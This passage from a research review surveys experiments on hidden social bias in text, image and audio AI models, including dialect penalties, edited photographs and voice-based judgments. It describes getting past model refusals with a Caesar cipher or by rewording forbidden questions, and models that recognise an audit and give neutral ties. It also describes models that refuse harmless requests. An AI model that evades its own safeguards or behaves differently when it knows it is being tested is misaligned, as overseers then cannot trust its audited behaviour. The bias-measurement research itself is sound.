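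In their indirect task, the model gets a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and has to write one label after each word. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for Ben, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even split. In one run on school subjects, GPT-4 gave five of the seven "girl" labels to the humanities and five of the seven "boy" labels to science, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In a run with "black" and "white", it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

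Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes in spring 2024 and found biased associations for 19 of them. Names had weaker effects than the words "black" and "white". The models associated some negative words with African and Arab names but showed no bias with Asian and Hispanic names.

Word pairs measure only associations, so the researchers also tested decisions. For hiring, they adapted a well-known experiment in which employers received job applications under White-sounding or Black-sounding names. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of two candidates, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for the secretarial post. The models declined about 20% of the decision tests and none of the word tests, which is consistent with refusals being triggered by recognisably sensitive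 requests.

GPT-4's decisions were much less biased when it was given one person at a time and answered yes or no. Each extra point on the word-association score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision, but GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. Having just written "black" after every unpleasant word, it may have continued the pattern in its decisions. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the association drives decisions when the prompt doesn't ask for the word list first.

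*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same contrast between direct and indirect measures in other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. Neither study compares a model before and after training, but *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does. It uses two versions of Llama 3 70B that share the same pre-training and differ only in later training, which makes the comparison much cleaner than one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

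The direct prompts asked how far the model agreed with pairings such as "black" with "revolver", and the indirect ones asked it to pair the words itself. On the direct prompts, biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the trained one. On the indirect prompts, where random pairing would give 50%, they rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, so training appeared to make the hidden bias worse.

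When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the words "black" and "white", the trained model's rate of biased pairings fell from 91.4% to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from chance. When the prompt said outright that the words were colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as without the hint. Sun and colleagues conclude that the trained model was reading "black" and "white" as colours, so it did not apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. Some of the biased pairings with "black" and "white" may therefore not be judgments about people, because English links blackness with gloom and guilt in many phrases that have nothing to do with race.

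When asked to pair names with words, an indirect task, the trained model leaned slightly away from the stereotype. This is some of the best evidence that training can change more than direct answers, at least when the group is easy to recognise.

### Newer models that reason first

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) reran the word test on newer models, using the 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. It compared the models' ordinary replies with those they gave after writing out intermediate reasoning.

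| Model family | Average bias, ordinary reply | Average bias, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Without reasoning, all four families still showed the bias, so it had survived into models released more than a year after GPT-4. With reasoning, it mostly disappeared in two families and hardly moved in the others. These are the closest results to a null among the text experiments, although even 0.130 is reliably above zero. (Both o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.)

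The Claude comparison is especially useful because both conditions used the same weights and differed only in whether reasoning was on. The association returned whenever reasoning was off, so it can't have been removed from the weights. Reasoning affected whether the association appeared in the answer, which amounts to suppression on this one task.

The GPT row compares two separate models, so other differences between them may contribute. Apsel and Jones also tested words with good or bad connotations but no connection to social groups, such as "restore" and "peddle", and reasoning made no significant difference for these. This suggests the models were applying something they had learned about stereotypes in particular. The result is also consistent with a model recognising a famous type of bias test and giving the approved answer, in which case a less familiar task might still reveal the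 bias. Stereotyping about race and guilt fell the most and stereotyping about skin tone the least, which fits either explanation.

### Dialect in later models

Dialect is harder to recognise as a test of racial bias than a list of names, and newer models still react to it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three models had received training meant to discourage racist text. When they saw one tweet at a time, they rated the Standard American English (SAE) versions higher on almost every positive trait and lower on the negative ones, but most differences were small to moderate. The gap for "articulate" was among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, and the gap for "determined" was below 0.2.

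The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. DeepSeek-V3's gap grew by about 52% on average, though some Llama versions showed no consistent increase. The direction agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding about relative decisions, but the increase may overstate the effect in a real shortlist. The paired tweets have the same meaning and differ only in dialect, so a model that has to score both has no other basis for scoring them differently, whereas real applicants differ in many ways.

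Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the side-by-side gaps even larger. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, whose models gave more favourable responses when race was explicit. But the two conditions are not equivalent, because Hofmann and colleagues' explicit prompts named Black people and contained no tweet, while these prompts contained a tweet and a dialect label. A model could describe Black people favourably and still mark down a text in AAE, with or without the label. The new result does show that naming the dialect is not enough to make the models treat the text fairly.

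They also tried to train the bias away by teaching Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. Of these studies, this one comes closest to training on the judgment itself. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half the traits, though the paper gives conflicting lists of which ones. In side-by-side ratings, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight. So even training aimed at the ratings, with examples in one format, did not reliably carry over to a slightly different format, and a refusal trained on direct questions would have to generalize further to change the ratings.

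Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, measured how often Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, which was given no images, refused to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"). In others the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in AAE or Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English). The models refused more often when the user said they were Black, and almost never when the prompt was in dialect. Answers to dialect prompts were also closer to the original Wikipedia text, but more negative in tone, particularly on politics and religion.

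Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training has attached refusals to explicit identity words, so a dialect is less likely to trigger them. This resembles the earlier finding that GPT-4V refused more often when the prompt described the user as transgender. Informality could also explain the result. The AAE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and the study had no equally casual version in standard English. The study also didn't measure what the models inferred about the user, and a model that had never connected the dialect with Black speakers would have produced the same low refusal rate. The experiment is good evidence about what triggers a refusal but weak evidence about the judgment behind it.

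Abdullah and Orji (2026) ran the broadest recent replication, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, on ten models with downloadable weights. They used 260 sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and measured the probabilities of adjectives relevant to choosing a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten models associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than SAE, and the penalty was larger for Pidgin. The AAE sentences come from the same collection of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues and Kondapally and colleagues used, so the three studies test different models but don't use independent sources of AAE text.

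### Is it race or grammar?

The gaps in the side-by-side study may reflect a penalty for non-standard grammar or casual language rather than an inference about race. The traits with the largest gaps, "articulate", "incoherent" and "unsophisticated", describe a piece of writing as much as its writer, and the prompt asked the models to rate the content of each tweet. Determination, which has little to do with style, had the smallest gap.

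Models prefer standard English even when nobody asks them about a person. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models with downloadable weights chose between two continuations of a real tweet. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Sentence structure triggered this preference most strongly, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

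Hofmann and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran several controls, each comparing the stereotype strength of AAE with that of another departure from SAE.

| Comparison text | Its stereotype strength | AAE in the same kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Appalachian English | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Indian English | 0.006 (not significant) | 0.029 |
| SAE with random errors | 0.048 | 0.097 |
| "fixin to", a Southern form | 0.033 | 0.070 for "finna" |
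| "he am going", an error found in neither dialect | −0.005 (not significant) | 0.013 to 0.111 for eight AAE features |

Random errors produced about half the effect of AAE, even though the models found the garbled text much harder to predict. If the models were reacting only to distance from standard English, the garbled text should have scored higher. The last row is more persuasive, because "he am going" is plainly ungrammatical but evokes no stereotype, while "she be drinking", which is grammatical in AAE, evokes a fairly strong one. The content of the stereotypes also points towards race. GPT-3.5's top five words for AAE included "dirty" and "suspicious", and it is hard to see why bad grammar would lead a model to choose either.

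The controls leave some room for the objection. Random errors still produced half the effect, which is a lot. The results also differ between models. In RoBERTa, an older language model, Indian English scored 0.046 and AAE 0.053, so the two were hardly distinguishable. None of the comparisons uses ordinary casual SAE. The translations often make the text more formal as well as changing the dialect, as when "Why you trippin" becomes "Why are you overreacting?" In one published pair, the AAE version contained a reclaimed racial slur, which came close to stating the speaker's race, and the translator replaced it with "guy". The tests of single features avoid both translation problems.

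Abdullah and Orji tested Nigerian Standard English, which signals the same nationality as Pidgin but has the prestige of an educated variety. The models favoured it over SAE for tenants but penalised it as the relationship became closer. The researchers read this as two separate effects, one of prestige and one of racial identity. Formality might also explain it, since a formal sentence suits a tenant's application better than a chat with a prospective roommate. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, which two native speakers then checked, and it may have made the standard ones rather stiff.

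Hofmann and colleagues ran the controls in the table only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, none of which had human-feedback training. The evidence that the effect is about race therefore comes from different models than the evidence that it survived human-feedback training. This is the most important gap, and running the same controls on a matched pair, such as Llama 3 before and after human-feedback training, would close it.

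Models might penalise AAE because they associate it with Black people or because they treat it as bad writing. The distinction makes little practical difference to an applicant who writes in AAE, because dialect is a proxy for race and the score is lower either way. It matters more for what the experiments show about training. If the first explanation is right, training the models to speak well of Black people left in place a racial judgment that dialect still triggers. If the second is right, the training never addressed the judgment about writing, and its survival isn't evidence that a favourable answer or a refusal conceals anything. The single-feature controls make the first explanation more likely for the older models, but it remains an extrapolation for the trained ones.

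## Experiments with photographs of people

Models usually answer direct text questions about groups favourably, but they often refuse direct questions about a person in a photograph. Researchers can compare those refusals with what models do when asked to edit the photograph, describe it or use it in a decision.

### Declining to say, agreeing to draw

Datta and colleagues tested two commercial image models, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image (Gemini) and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini (GPT), on 1,002 AI-generated faces. They asked both models directly about the sexual orientation of 150 randomly chosen faces, and both consistently declined to answer. When they showed the models two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, Gemini declined 92% of the time and GPT 91%.

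In one published reply, the model refused to compare two people and wrote that a photograph can't reveal sexual orientation, but added that "Image B exhibits some features often associated with the LGBTQ community". So it had compared the two pictures, and it disclosed the result in its refusal. This is a single reply, but unlike most of the study, it bears directly on whether the model forms a judgment about a particular picture.

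The editing requests were worded like "Make the person in the photo look Hispanic and gay" and told the model not to add people, flags or symbols. In a pilot, the models had sometimes indicated orientation by adding a romantic partner or a rainbow pin. Each face received eight requests, one for each combination of four ethnic labels and two orientations.

Gemini refused at most 0.11% of these requests in any of the three datasets that supplied the faces. GPT refused between 16.6% and 29.9% after five tries, and sometimes refused a request and then carried out an identical one. It refused "gay" edits more often than "straight" ones. In a small check with 100 photographs of real people, Gemini refused 2.75% of requests and GPT refused 21.25%.

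### What the separability test measures

A model could comply with these requests and still avoid stereotyping if its "gay" and "straight" pictures looked alike. To check, Datta and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell the two sets apart. On a test set with equal numbers of each, random guessing would score about 50%.

A higher score puts a lower limit on how different the sets are. If a classifier is right a fraction a of the time, then

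TV ≥ 2a − 1,

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. This holds because even the best possible classifier can only reach an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2.

As a control, the researchers split each set in half and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart. They also ran the test on Qwen, an image model with downloadable weights that complied with every request. The ranges cover two types of classifier.

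| Comparison | Gemini | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Straight" against "straight" | 50–52% | 51% | 48–51% |
| "Gay" against "gay" | 50–53% | 50–52% | 51% |
| "Straight" against "gay" | 83–84% | 87–88% | 84–90% |

An accuracy of 88% means a distance of at least 0.76, so GPT's two sets overlap rather little.

The test picks up any consistent difference between the two sets of pictures, including trivial ones. Accuracy was still 85% when the researchers cropped the pictures to the face, so the background can't explain the result. Expression explains some of it, since mouth shape differed between the sets and accuracy fell to 72% when the test used only faces with a fairly neutral mouth.

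Datta and colleagues also estimated which parts of the face a classifier relied on, and found that skin and hair counted most. Those estimates are shares of a total, though, and skin and hair cover most of a portrait, so they would tend to come out ahead anyway. The difference between the sexes is more interesting. Hair accounted for about 49% of the total in female-looking faces and 22% to 27% in male-looking ones, which fits an old stereotype about lesbians and short hair. (Longer hair also takes up more of the picture.)

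### Character sketches and criminal records

The researchers next gave the edited pictures to GPT and Gemini without mentioning the edit. They asked each model to imagine the person as a character in a novel and describe their job, personality, hobbies and habits in three to five sentences. This produced 28,472 sketches.

Characters based on "gay" pictures more often had jobs in fashion, theatre and clothing, while those based on "straight" pictures were more often linked to contact sports and soccer. Jewellery designers and fashion stylists were especially common among men in "gay" pictures, and nurses among women in "straight" ones. Surnames matched the ethnicity each picture was edited to show, with Chen and Tanaka common for "Asian" pictures and Torres and Ramirez for "Hispanic" ones.

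Another variant used requests to make someone look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. With the original wording, a classifier told GPT's two sets of images apart about 97% of the time, but the task was easy because GPT drew police placards and mugshot backgrounds. GPT also refused 79.3% of the requests for a Black person with a criminal record, compared with 17.3% for a Black person without one.

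Datta and colleagues then added a ban on text, placards and mugshot framing. Both models complied with more than 97% of requests, and accuracy was 86% for GPT and 77% for Gemini. A prompt about a character in a thriller produced accuracies of 87% and 71%, respectively. These figures come from three runs each and have margins of error of about 10 to 12 points, but they are clearly above the controls. Most of GPT's refusals disappeared after the ban on props, even though the request still involved linking a face to crime.

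### A stored stereotype or a judgment about a person

The editing requests name the attribute, so they show a stereotype but not whether the models apply it to anyone. A model samples from p(image | "gay") to draw a "gay" face, but it would have to estimate p("gay" | image) to judge a photograph. Bayes' rule relates the two in theory, but how a neural network generates images may not be consistent with how it classifies them.

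The sketches come closer to a test of judgment because the model sees only a picture, but the picture already contains the stereotype. Suppose the editing model puts a man in a patterned silk shirt because the request said "gay". A model that had never connected silk shirts with sexual orientation might still make him a fashion stylist because of the shirt. To tell whether the model is responding to the shirt or to a guess about the man's orientation, researchers would need ordinary photographs in which one cue varied while the clothing stayed the same.

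The study also didn't test a version of either commercial model without refusal training. Qwen is the nearest substitute. It never refused, and its pictures were about as separable as the other models', as one would expect if refusal training left the stereotype alone. But Qwen is a different model trained on different data, and in the criminality variant its pictures were barely separable (54% and 61%). Models can evidently differ in their stereotypes for reasons unrelated to refusals.

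It is also unclear whether the contrast between OpenAI's text replies and its images comes from a single model. The OpenAI model named in the paper is an image generator. If a different OpenAI model wrote the text replies, then one model declined to judge and another agreed to draw, which is weaker evidence of what refusal training does to a single network.

### Income, education and a cipher

In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked the same models several kinds of question, using 700 web photographs balanced across two sexes, five ethnic groups and seven occupations. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how current products behave.

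In one direct test, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about the income, education, politics or religion of the person in a single photograph. In another, they asked for a yes-or-no comparison of two people's income or education. They also repeated both tests in a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet and often gets past refusals.

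Each comparison came in two versions with opposite correct answers, so a model with a view about the two people should answer yes to one and no to the other. Giving the same answer to both expresses no view. The last two columns show how often models gave different answers about income.

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice in cipher | Different answers, plain | Different answers, cipher |
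|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Refused 99.7% | Answered | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | Refused 100% | Refused 100% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Refused 98.8% | Answered | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Answered | Could not follow it | 11.4% | – |
| LLaVA 1.6 | Answered | Could not follow it | 0% | – |

GPT-4o answered the plain comparisons, but it gave the same reply to both versions every time, so its answers were as uninformative as refusals. Counting how often a model replies would not have shown this.

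Gemini's rise from 7.1% to 30% seems to reveal a judgment that ordinary phrasing had held back, but it could also come from confusion over the cipher. A model answering at random would give different answers half the time, and the measure doesn't check whether the answers favour any group.

The multiple-choice answers in cipher are better evidence because they can be compared across groups. Gemini assigned higher incomes to men than to women, and both Gemini and GPT-4V associated higher education more with men. Changing the wording got past these two models' refusals, and their answers still varied with gender, which is evidence against the underlying judgment having been completely removed.

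The size of the differences is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues measured them by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. For religion, the highest values for any ethnic group were 0.020 for GPT-4V and 0.037 for Gemini, compared with 0.163 for Llama and 0.195 for LLaVA, neither of which had refused the question. Safety training may have weakened the stereotype as well as blocking the answer, or the cipher may have made the answers cruder. GPT-4V, for example, called everyone a Christian. For income, however, Gemini's values for ethnic groups (0.024 to 0.035) were higher than those of either model that answered freely.

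In one of two indirect tasks that followed, each model wrote 16 descriptions of every photograph. "Doctor" was characteristic of Gemini's and LLaVA's descriptions of men, and "nurses" of LLaVA's descriptions of women, although the photographs included as many male nurses and female doctors as female nurses and male doctors. Neither word stood out in GPT-4V's or GPT-4o's descriptions. Many of the other characteristic words referred to things in the pictures, such as a hijab or a laptop, and web photographs of different groups differ in such things.

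In the other task, the model completed a personal information form with 20 fields, of which five were already filled in at random. Huang and colleagues looked for fields that strongly affected others, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D( P(aⱼ) ‖ P(aⱼ | aᵢ = c) ),

which measures how far the answers in field j shift when field i has the value c. They found 370 strong links and asked people to rate how socially biased each one was. Being an athlete, for example, predicted being a Christian. Llama refused 94.3% of the forms, and LLaVA could not complete 57.3% of them.

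The models received the form as an image of text, with no face in it. It therefore tests associations between words, as the name and dialect experiments did, and does not test how models judge people from photographs. Many of the links may also be noise, because the researchers gave each model 400 forms and excluded only links that rested on a single completed form, so some could rest on two.

Whether a model refuses depends on the format of the question as well as its subject. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) tested five vision-language models in *Ask Me Again Differently* and similarly concluded that measuring bias with questions about images requires several wordings of each question.

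### The same question with and without the picture

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline the same requests in text and with a picture. Its bias section has 378 questions that nobody could properly answer from appearance, such as which of two pictured people a landlord should accept as a tenant, so the correct response is to decline. For the text-only control, a language model merged the picture and question into one written sentence.

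The benchmark covers 16 models, 13 of which have a text-only control. The table gives the percentage of questions each one declined.

| Model | Text only | With picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 26.4 | 4.5 |
| Ovis 2.5 9B | 24.7 | 8.2 |
| MiniCPM 4.5 8B | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.2 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.3 | 42.9 |
| InternVL3 8B | 34.8 | 47.2 |
| InternVL3 14B | 49.9 | 54.5 |
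| Qwen3-VL 4B | 39.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 48.1 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, reasoning | 42.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, reasoning | 47.9 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9 | 18.9 |

Ten of the 13 models declined less often when they saw the picture. The three without controls, Llama 3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.6, declined 50.3%, 37.8% and 27.8% of the picture questions. (The paper's main results differ from its control results by a few points for most models, but for Gemma 3 4B they give 22.8% with the picture instead of 44.4%, which would reverse the direction of its gap.)

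The ordinary and reasoning 8B versions of Qwen3-VL declined almost equally often in text. With a picture, the reasoning version declined to judge people by their looks less than half as often as the ordinary one, even though reasoning had reduced bias in some models on the word-association test.

Part of the gap between text and pictures may come from the control. Describing a picture in a sentence puts the cue into words, and a phrase like "the man with neck tattoos" may trigger a refusal that a picture of the tattoos does not. Haq and Saldías suggested that stated identities may likewise trigger refusals that dialect does not.

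Liu and colleagues also argue that some apparent safety gains come from a general tendency to refuse. Their best example is the ordinary Qwen3-VL 8B. It ranked first on requests that become dangerous only when text and picture are combined, handling 70.3% of them safely, but last on harmless requests that sound alarming, answering only 63.1%. Ovis 2.5 answered 90% of the harmless requests but handled only 36.2% of the dangerous ones safely.

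The argument is plausible for Qwen3-VL but weaker as a general rule. Across all 16 models, the reported scores give a correlation of about −0.3 between answering harmless requests and either safety or declining biased questions. With so few models, chance could easily produce that. Gemini 3 Pro did well on both safety and harmless requests, at 66.6% and 93.4%. (The control results give Qwen3-VL 8B 84.1% on harmless requests, but that figure and several near it match other models' main scores, so the rows have probably slipped.)

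The scoring is a more basic limitation for the question of judgment. A model gets credit for declining and none for naming a person, no matter whom it names. A model that chose tenants at random would score as badly as one that always rejected the man with tattoos. CSR-Bench therefore measures how well refusals carry over from text to pictures, but it can't detect a judgment behind a refusal.

### Decisions with a photograph attached

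Decision experiments avoid this problem by giving the model a task it will carry out and checking whether the result depends on the face. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) had four vision-language models score résumés from 0 to 100 for five occupations, with and without an AI-generated profile photo. They built the 60,884 résumés from US population statistics, so that qualifications varied with sex, ethnicity and age roughly as they do among real workers.

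Their main measure is the natural direct effect of sex,

E[Y(man, W(woman))] − E[Y(woman)].

Here Y is the score and W stands for the applicant's education, experience, name and state. The formula gives the change in score if the applicant were a man while everything in W stayed as it would be for a woman. A positive value favours men.

Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 combinations of model and occupation. The largest increase was for InternVL2 8B scoring construction labourers, from 0.14 points to 7.36. For GPT-4o and the same job, the effect grew from 0.02 to 1.16. Photos sometimes favoured women instead of men, as when GPT-4o's preference for women as schoolteachers grew from 0.36 points to 0.91.

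The results without photos help show how much error to expect. A model that sees no photo can learn an applicant's sex only from the text, mainly the name. Since W includes the name, the direct effect should be close to zero. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an effect of 2.96 points for construction labourers without a photo, which fell to 0.44 with one. Yu and colleagues attribute such effects to the model inferring sex from the résumé, but their analysis sorted first names into broad categories, so it probably counted some of the name's influence as part of the "direct" effect. This error could explain GPT-4o's changes, but InternVL's jump is much too large.

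The InternVL result is the clearest sign in these experiments that a pictured person's apparent sex can change a decision. It doesn't show that a model refused to state a judgment it was using, because the study did not ask the models direct questions about the photos. GPT-4o had refused all of Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about a pictured person, including those on education, but its effects here are too small to show that it was using a judgment it would not state.

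Adding a photo is also a less direct test than swapping one. In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) swapped photos. They paired the facts of Indian bail cases with Illinois mugshots of Black and White men and women, using the same cases for each group, and asked four models with downloadable weights whether to grant bail. They found no statistically significant differences between the groups, although the models denied bail to men slightly more often.

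That near-null result is only weakly reassuring, because the models were bad at the task. Qwen2.5-VL agreed with the real decision only 42% of the time, and its reported error rates imply that it denied bail to nearly nine in ten people, including most of those whom judges had released. Because it denied bail to almost everyone, a face could make little difference to its decisions. InternVL3.5 was more accurate, at 58%, and its results for the four groups were also close to one another.

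Swapping one mugshot for another changes clothing, expression and lighting as well as race or sex. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) keeps the candidate the same and uses an editing system to change clothes, accessories and setting. A model playing a recruiter then chooses between two of the pictures, so its preference reflects presentation rather than identity. Changing only apparent race or sex, with presentation fixed, would provide the matched inputs that the hiring and bail studies lack.

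Models can recognise even a well-matched experiment as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic effect after correction for multiple tests. But the models nearly always recognised a transparent audit, and they declared a tie whenever two applications differed in only one detail, even a hobby. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect measured in the study. Models would probably recognise a test that pairs identical résumés with different faces just as easily, so a tie would be weak evidence that they ignore faces when applicants differ in the usual ways.

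## Experiments with speakers' voices

Speech is easier to control than photographs, because two people can read the same sentence, or a synthesizer can produce it in two voices. If a system transcribed both recordings correctly and passed only the text to a language model, the model would receive identical inputs. If an audio model's answers to the two recordings differ by more than random variation, the sound of the voice caused the difference.

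### Matched recordings and paired terms

Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, tested eight audio models on 1,370 recordings of everyday speech. They paired each recording of a woman with one of similar length in which a man of similar age and accent said the same words. Real speakers supplied 970 of the recordings, and a synthesizer generated the other 400.

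The models heard one recording at a time and chose which of two terms better described the speaker. Twelve pairs were occupations from the same field with very different shares of women in US labour statistics, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". Another twelve were adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional". With three wordings of each question, each model gave 49,320 answers about occupations and the same number about adjectives.

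The score is a log odds ratio,

LOR = log [ (N_mm × N_ff) / (N_fm × N_mf) ].

N_mm counts how often the model gave a man the stereotypically male term, and N_ff counts how often it gave a woman the stereotypically female term. N_fm counts male terms given to women, and N_mf counts female terms given to men. A positive score means the choices follow the stereotype.

Suppose a model hears 100 men and 100 women, and calls 60 of the men and 45 of the women lawyers and the other 40 men and 55 women legal assistants. The score is log[(60 × 55) / (45 × 40)] = log 1.83, or about 0.61. A tendency to favor one term regardless of the speaker's sex cancels out, so a model that called 90 men and 90 women lawyers would score 0. When the choices are close to an even split, a quarter of the score is roughly the difference between the shares of men and women called lawyers, here 15 percentage points.

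For four of the models, Holtermann and colleagues also replaced the recording with its transcript, preceded by a popular male or female name.

| Model | Occupations, voice | Occupations, name in text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, name in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.629 | 0.233 | 0.341 | 0.085 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.371 | 0.154 | 0.159 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.315 | 0.062 | 0.214 | 0.138 |
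| GPT-4o Audio | 0.090 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.028 (not significant) |
| MERaLiON-1 | 0.079 | – | 0.080 | – |
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.037 (not significant) | – | 0.007 (not significant) | – |
| Voxtral | 0.029 (not significant) | – | −0.040 (not significant) | – |
| Llama-Omni 2 | 0.017 (not significant) | – | −0.010 (not significant) | – |

Gemini Pro's gap on occupations was about 16 points when the cue was a voice and 6 when it was a name. Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice amplifies bias, and in three of the four models it clearly did. But the comparison changes the cue as well as the modality, since a name in front of a transcript is easier to overlook than a voice that runs through the whole recording.

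The three models with no significant bias may not have detected the speaker's gender. When asked for it, Gemini Pro was right 99% of the time, Voxtral 53.5% and Llama-Omni 36%. In general, models that detected gender poorly scored close to zero on the term choices. A model can't use a cue it doesn't detect, so these scores are weak evidence about whether the models hold the stereotype.

The gaps also appeared when models wrote freely. Gemini Pro was asked to profile a man and a woman from recordings of them saying the same words. Its odds of using "authoritative" were about ten times as high for the man as for the woman, while its odds of using "engaging" were about six times as high for the woman.

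### Changing the pitch

Holtermann and colleagues also sorted the recordings into eight groups by pitch. All eight models chose stereotypically female terms more often for the highest voices than for the lowest. For occupations, Gemini Pro's share of female terms rose from 49.9% to 68.2%, and GPT-4o's from 45.0% to 51.5%. But the shares for Voxtral and Llama-Omni also rose by about 4 points, although neither model had shown gender bias in the matched comparison. Sorting by pitch breaks up the matched pairs, so the high and low groups may differ in their sentences, accents or recording quality. Such differences could also explain some of GPT-4o's 6.5-point rise.

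Altering the pitch of a recording avoids this problem because the speaker and words stay the same. The researchers lowered the highest voices, which had a median of 219 Hz, in steps towards the 99 Hz of the lowest group. The models' adjectives shifted gradually towards those they had chosen for low voices. Before the change, Gemini Pro chose female adjectives for 61.2% of the high voices and 46.7% of the low ones. Afterwards, the figures were 47.1% and 46.6%, and the difference was no longer significant for any model once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

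That result partly follows from the method, because the researchers reported, for each model, the step at which its answers came closest to those for low voices. On average, this was 81% of the way down. The pitch software itself also affected answers. A shift too small to hear raised Gemini Flash's share of female adjectives for low voices from 25.2% to 34.2%, which is more than the original difference between its answers for high and low voices. Holtermann and colleagues allowed for this by processing both groups. The gradual shift is still good evidence that pitch influences the choices. Lowering the pitch as a remedy is like blurring a face, since it withholds the cue without changing how the model uses it.

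### GPT-4o Audio, which would not state a gender

GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to say whether a speaker was a man or a woman. OpenAI had trained it to refuse to infer gender identity from a voice, and OpenAI's rule also covered occupation and personality. Yet it readily chose between "lawyer" and "legal assistant". The reported margin of error on its occupation score is so narrow that the model must have given usable answers to at least about 48,000 of the 49,320 questions. Presenting a forbidden question as a choice between two terms was evidently enough to avoid the refusal.

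The exact scores are weak evidence that GPT-4o used the speaker's gender while refusing to state it. A score of 0.090 for occupations means a gap of about 2 points between men and women, and 0.054 for adjectives means little more than 1 point. Both are statistically significant in the paper's test, but the test treats all the answers as independent, even though each recording supplied 36 of them for each kind of term. The occupation result could be due to chance if the true margin of error were 2.5 times the reported one, and the adjective result could be if it were 1.6 times.

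GPT-4o is also the exception to the finding that voice produces more bias than text. With names, its occupation score was 0.399, a gap of about 10 points and the highest text score of the four models. So GPT-4o does associate gender with occupations, and a name brings the association out far more than a voice does. (Its interface required an audio file even for the text test, so the researchers attached a silent one.)

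Refusal training might have caused this by making GPT-4o less inclined to use cues in a speaker's voice for anything. If so, training on the direct question also weakened the judgment when it was elicited in other ways. OpenAI also checked that GPT-4o behaved consistently across users' voices, and efforts to make it do so could have had the same effect. Or GPT-4o may never have been good at hearing gender, but its refusals made that impossible to check. Comparing it with a version that had no refusal training would help to separate these explanations, but nobody outside OpenAI can run that test.

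### When the topic contradicts the voice

A later experiment did get OpenAI's model to answer. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype*, wrote first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics and had a male and a female synthetic voice read each one. They then asked five models to judge, in one word, whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman. GPT-4o Audio gave a usable answer for 169 of the 180 recordings, so its refusal must depend on the wording or on the version of the model.

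The table shows how often each model got the gender wrong, in percent. The columns for matching and neutral topics combine the three languages.

| Model | Topic matches voice | Neutral topic | Topic contradicts voice, English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
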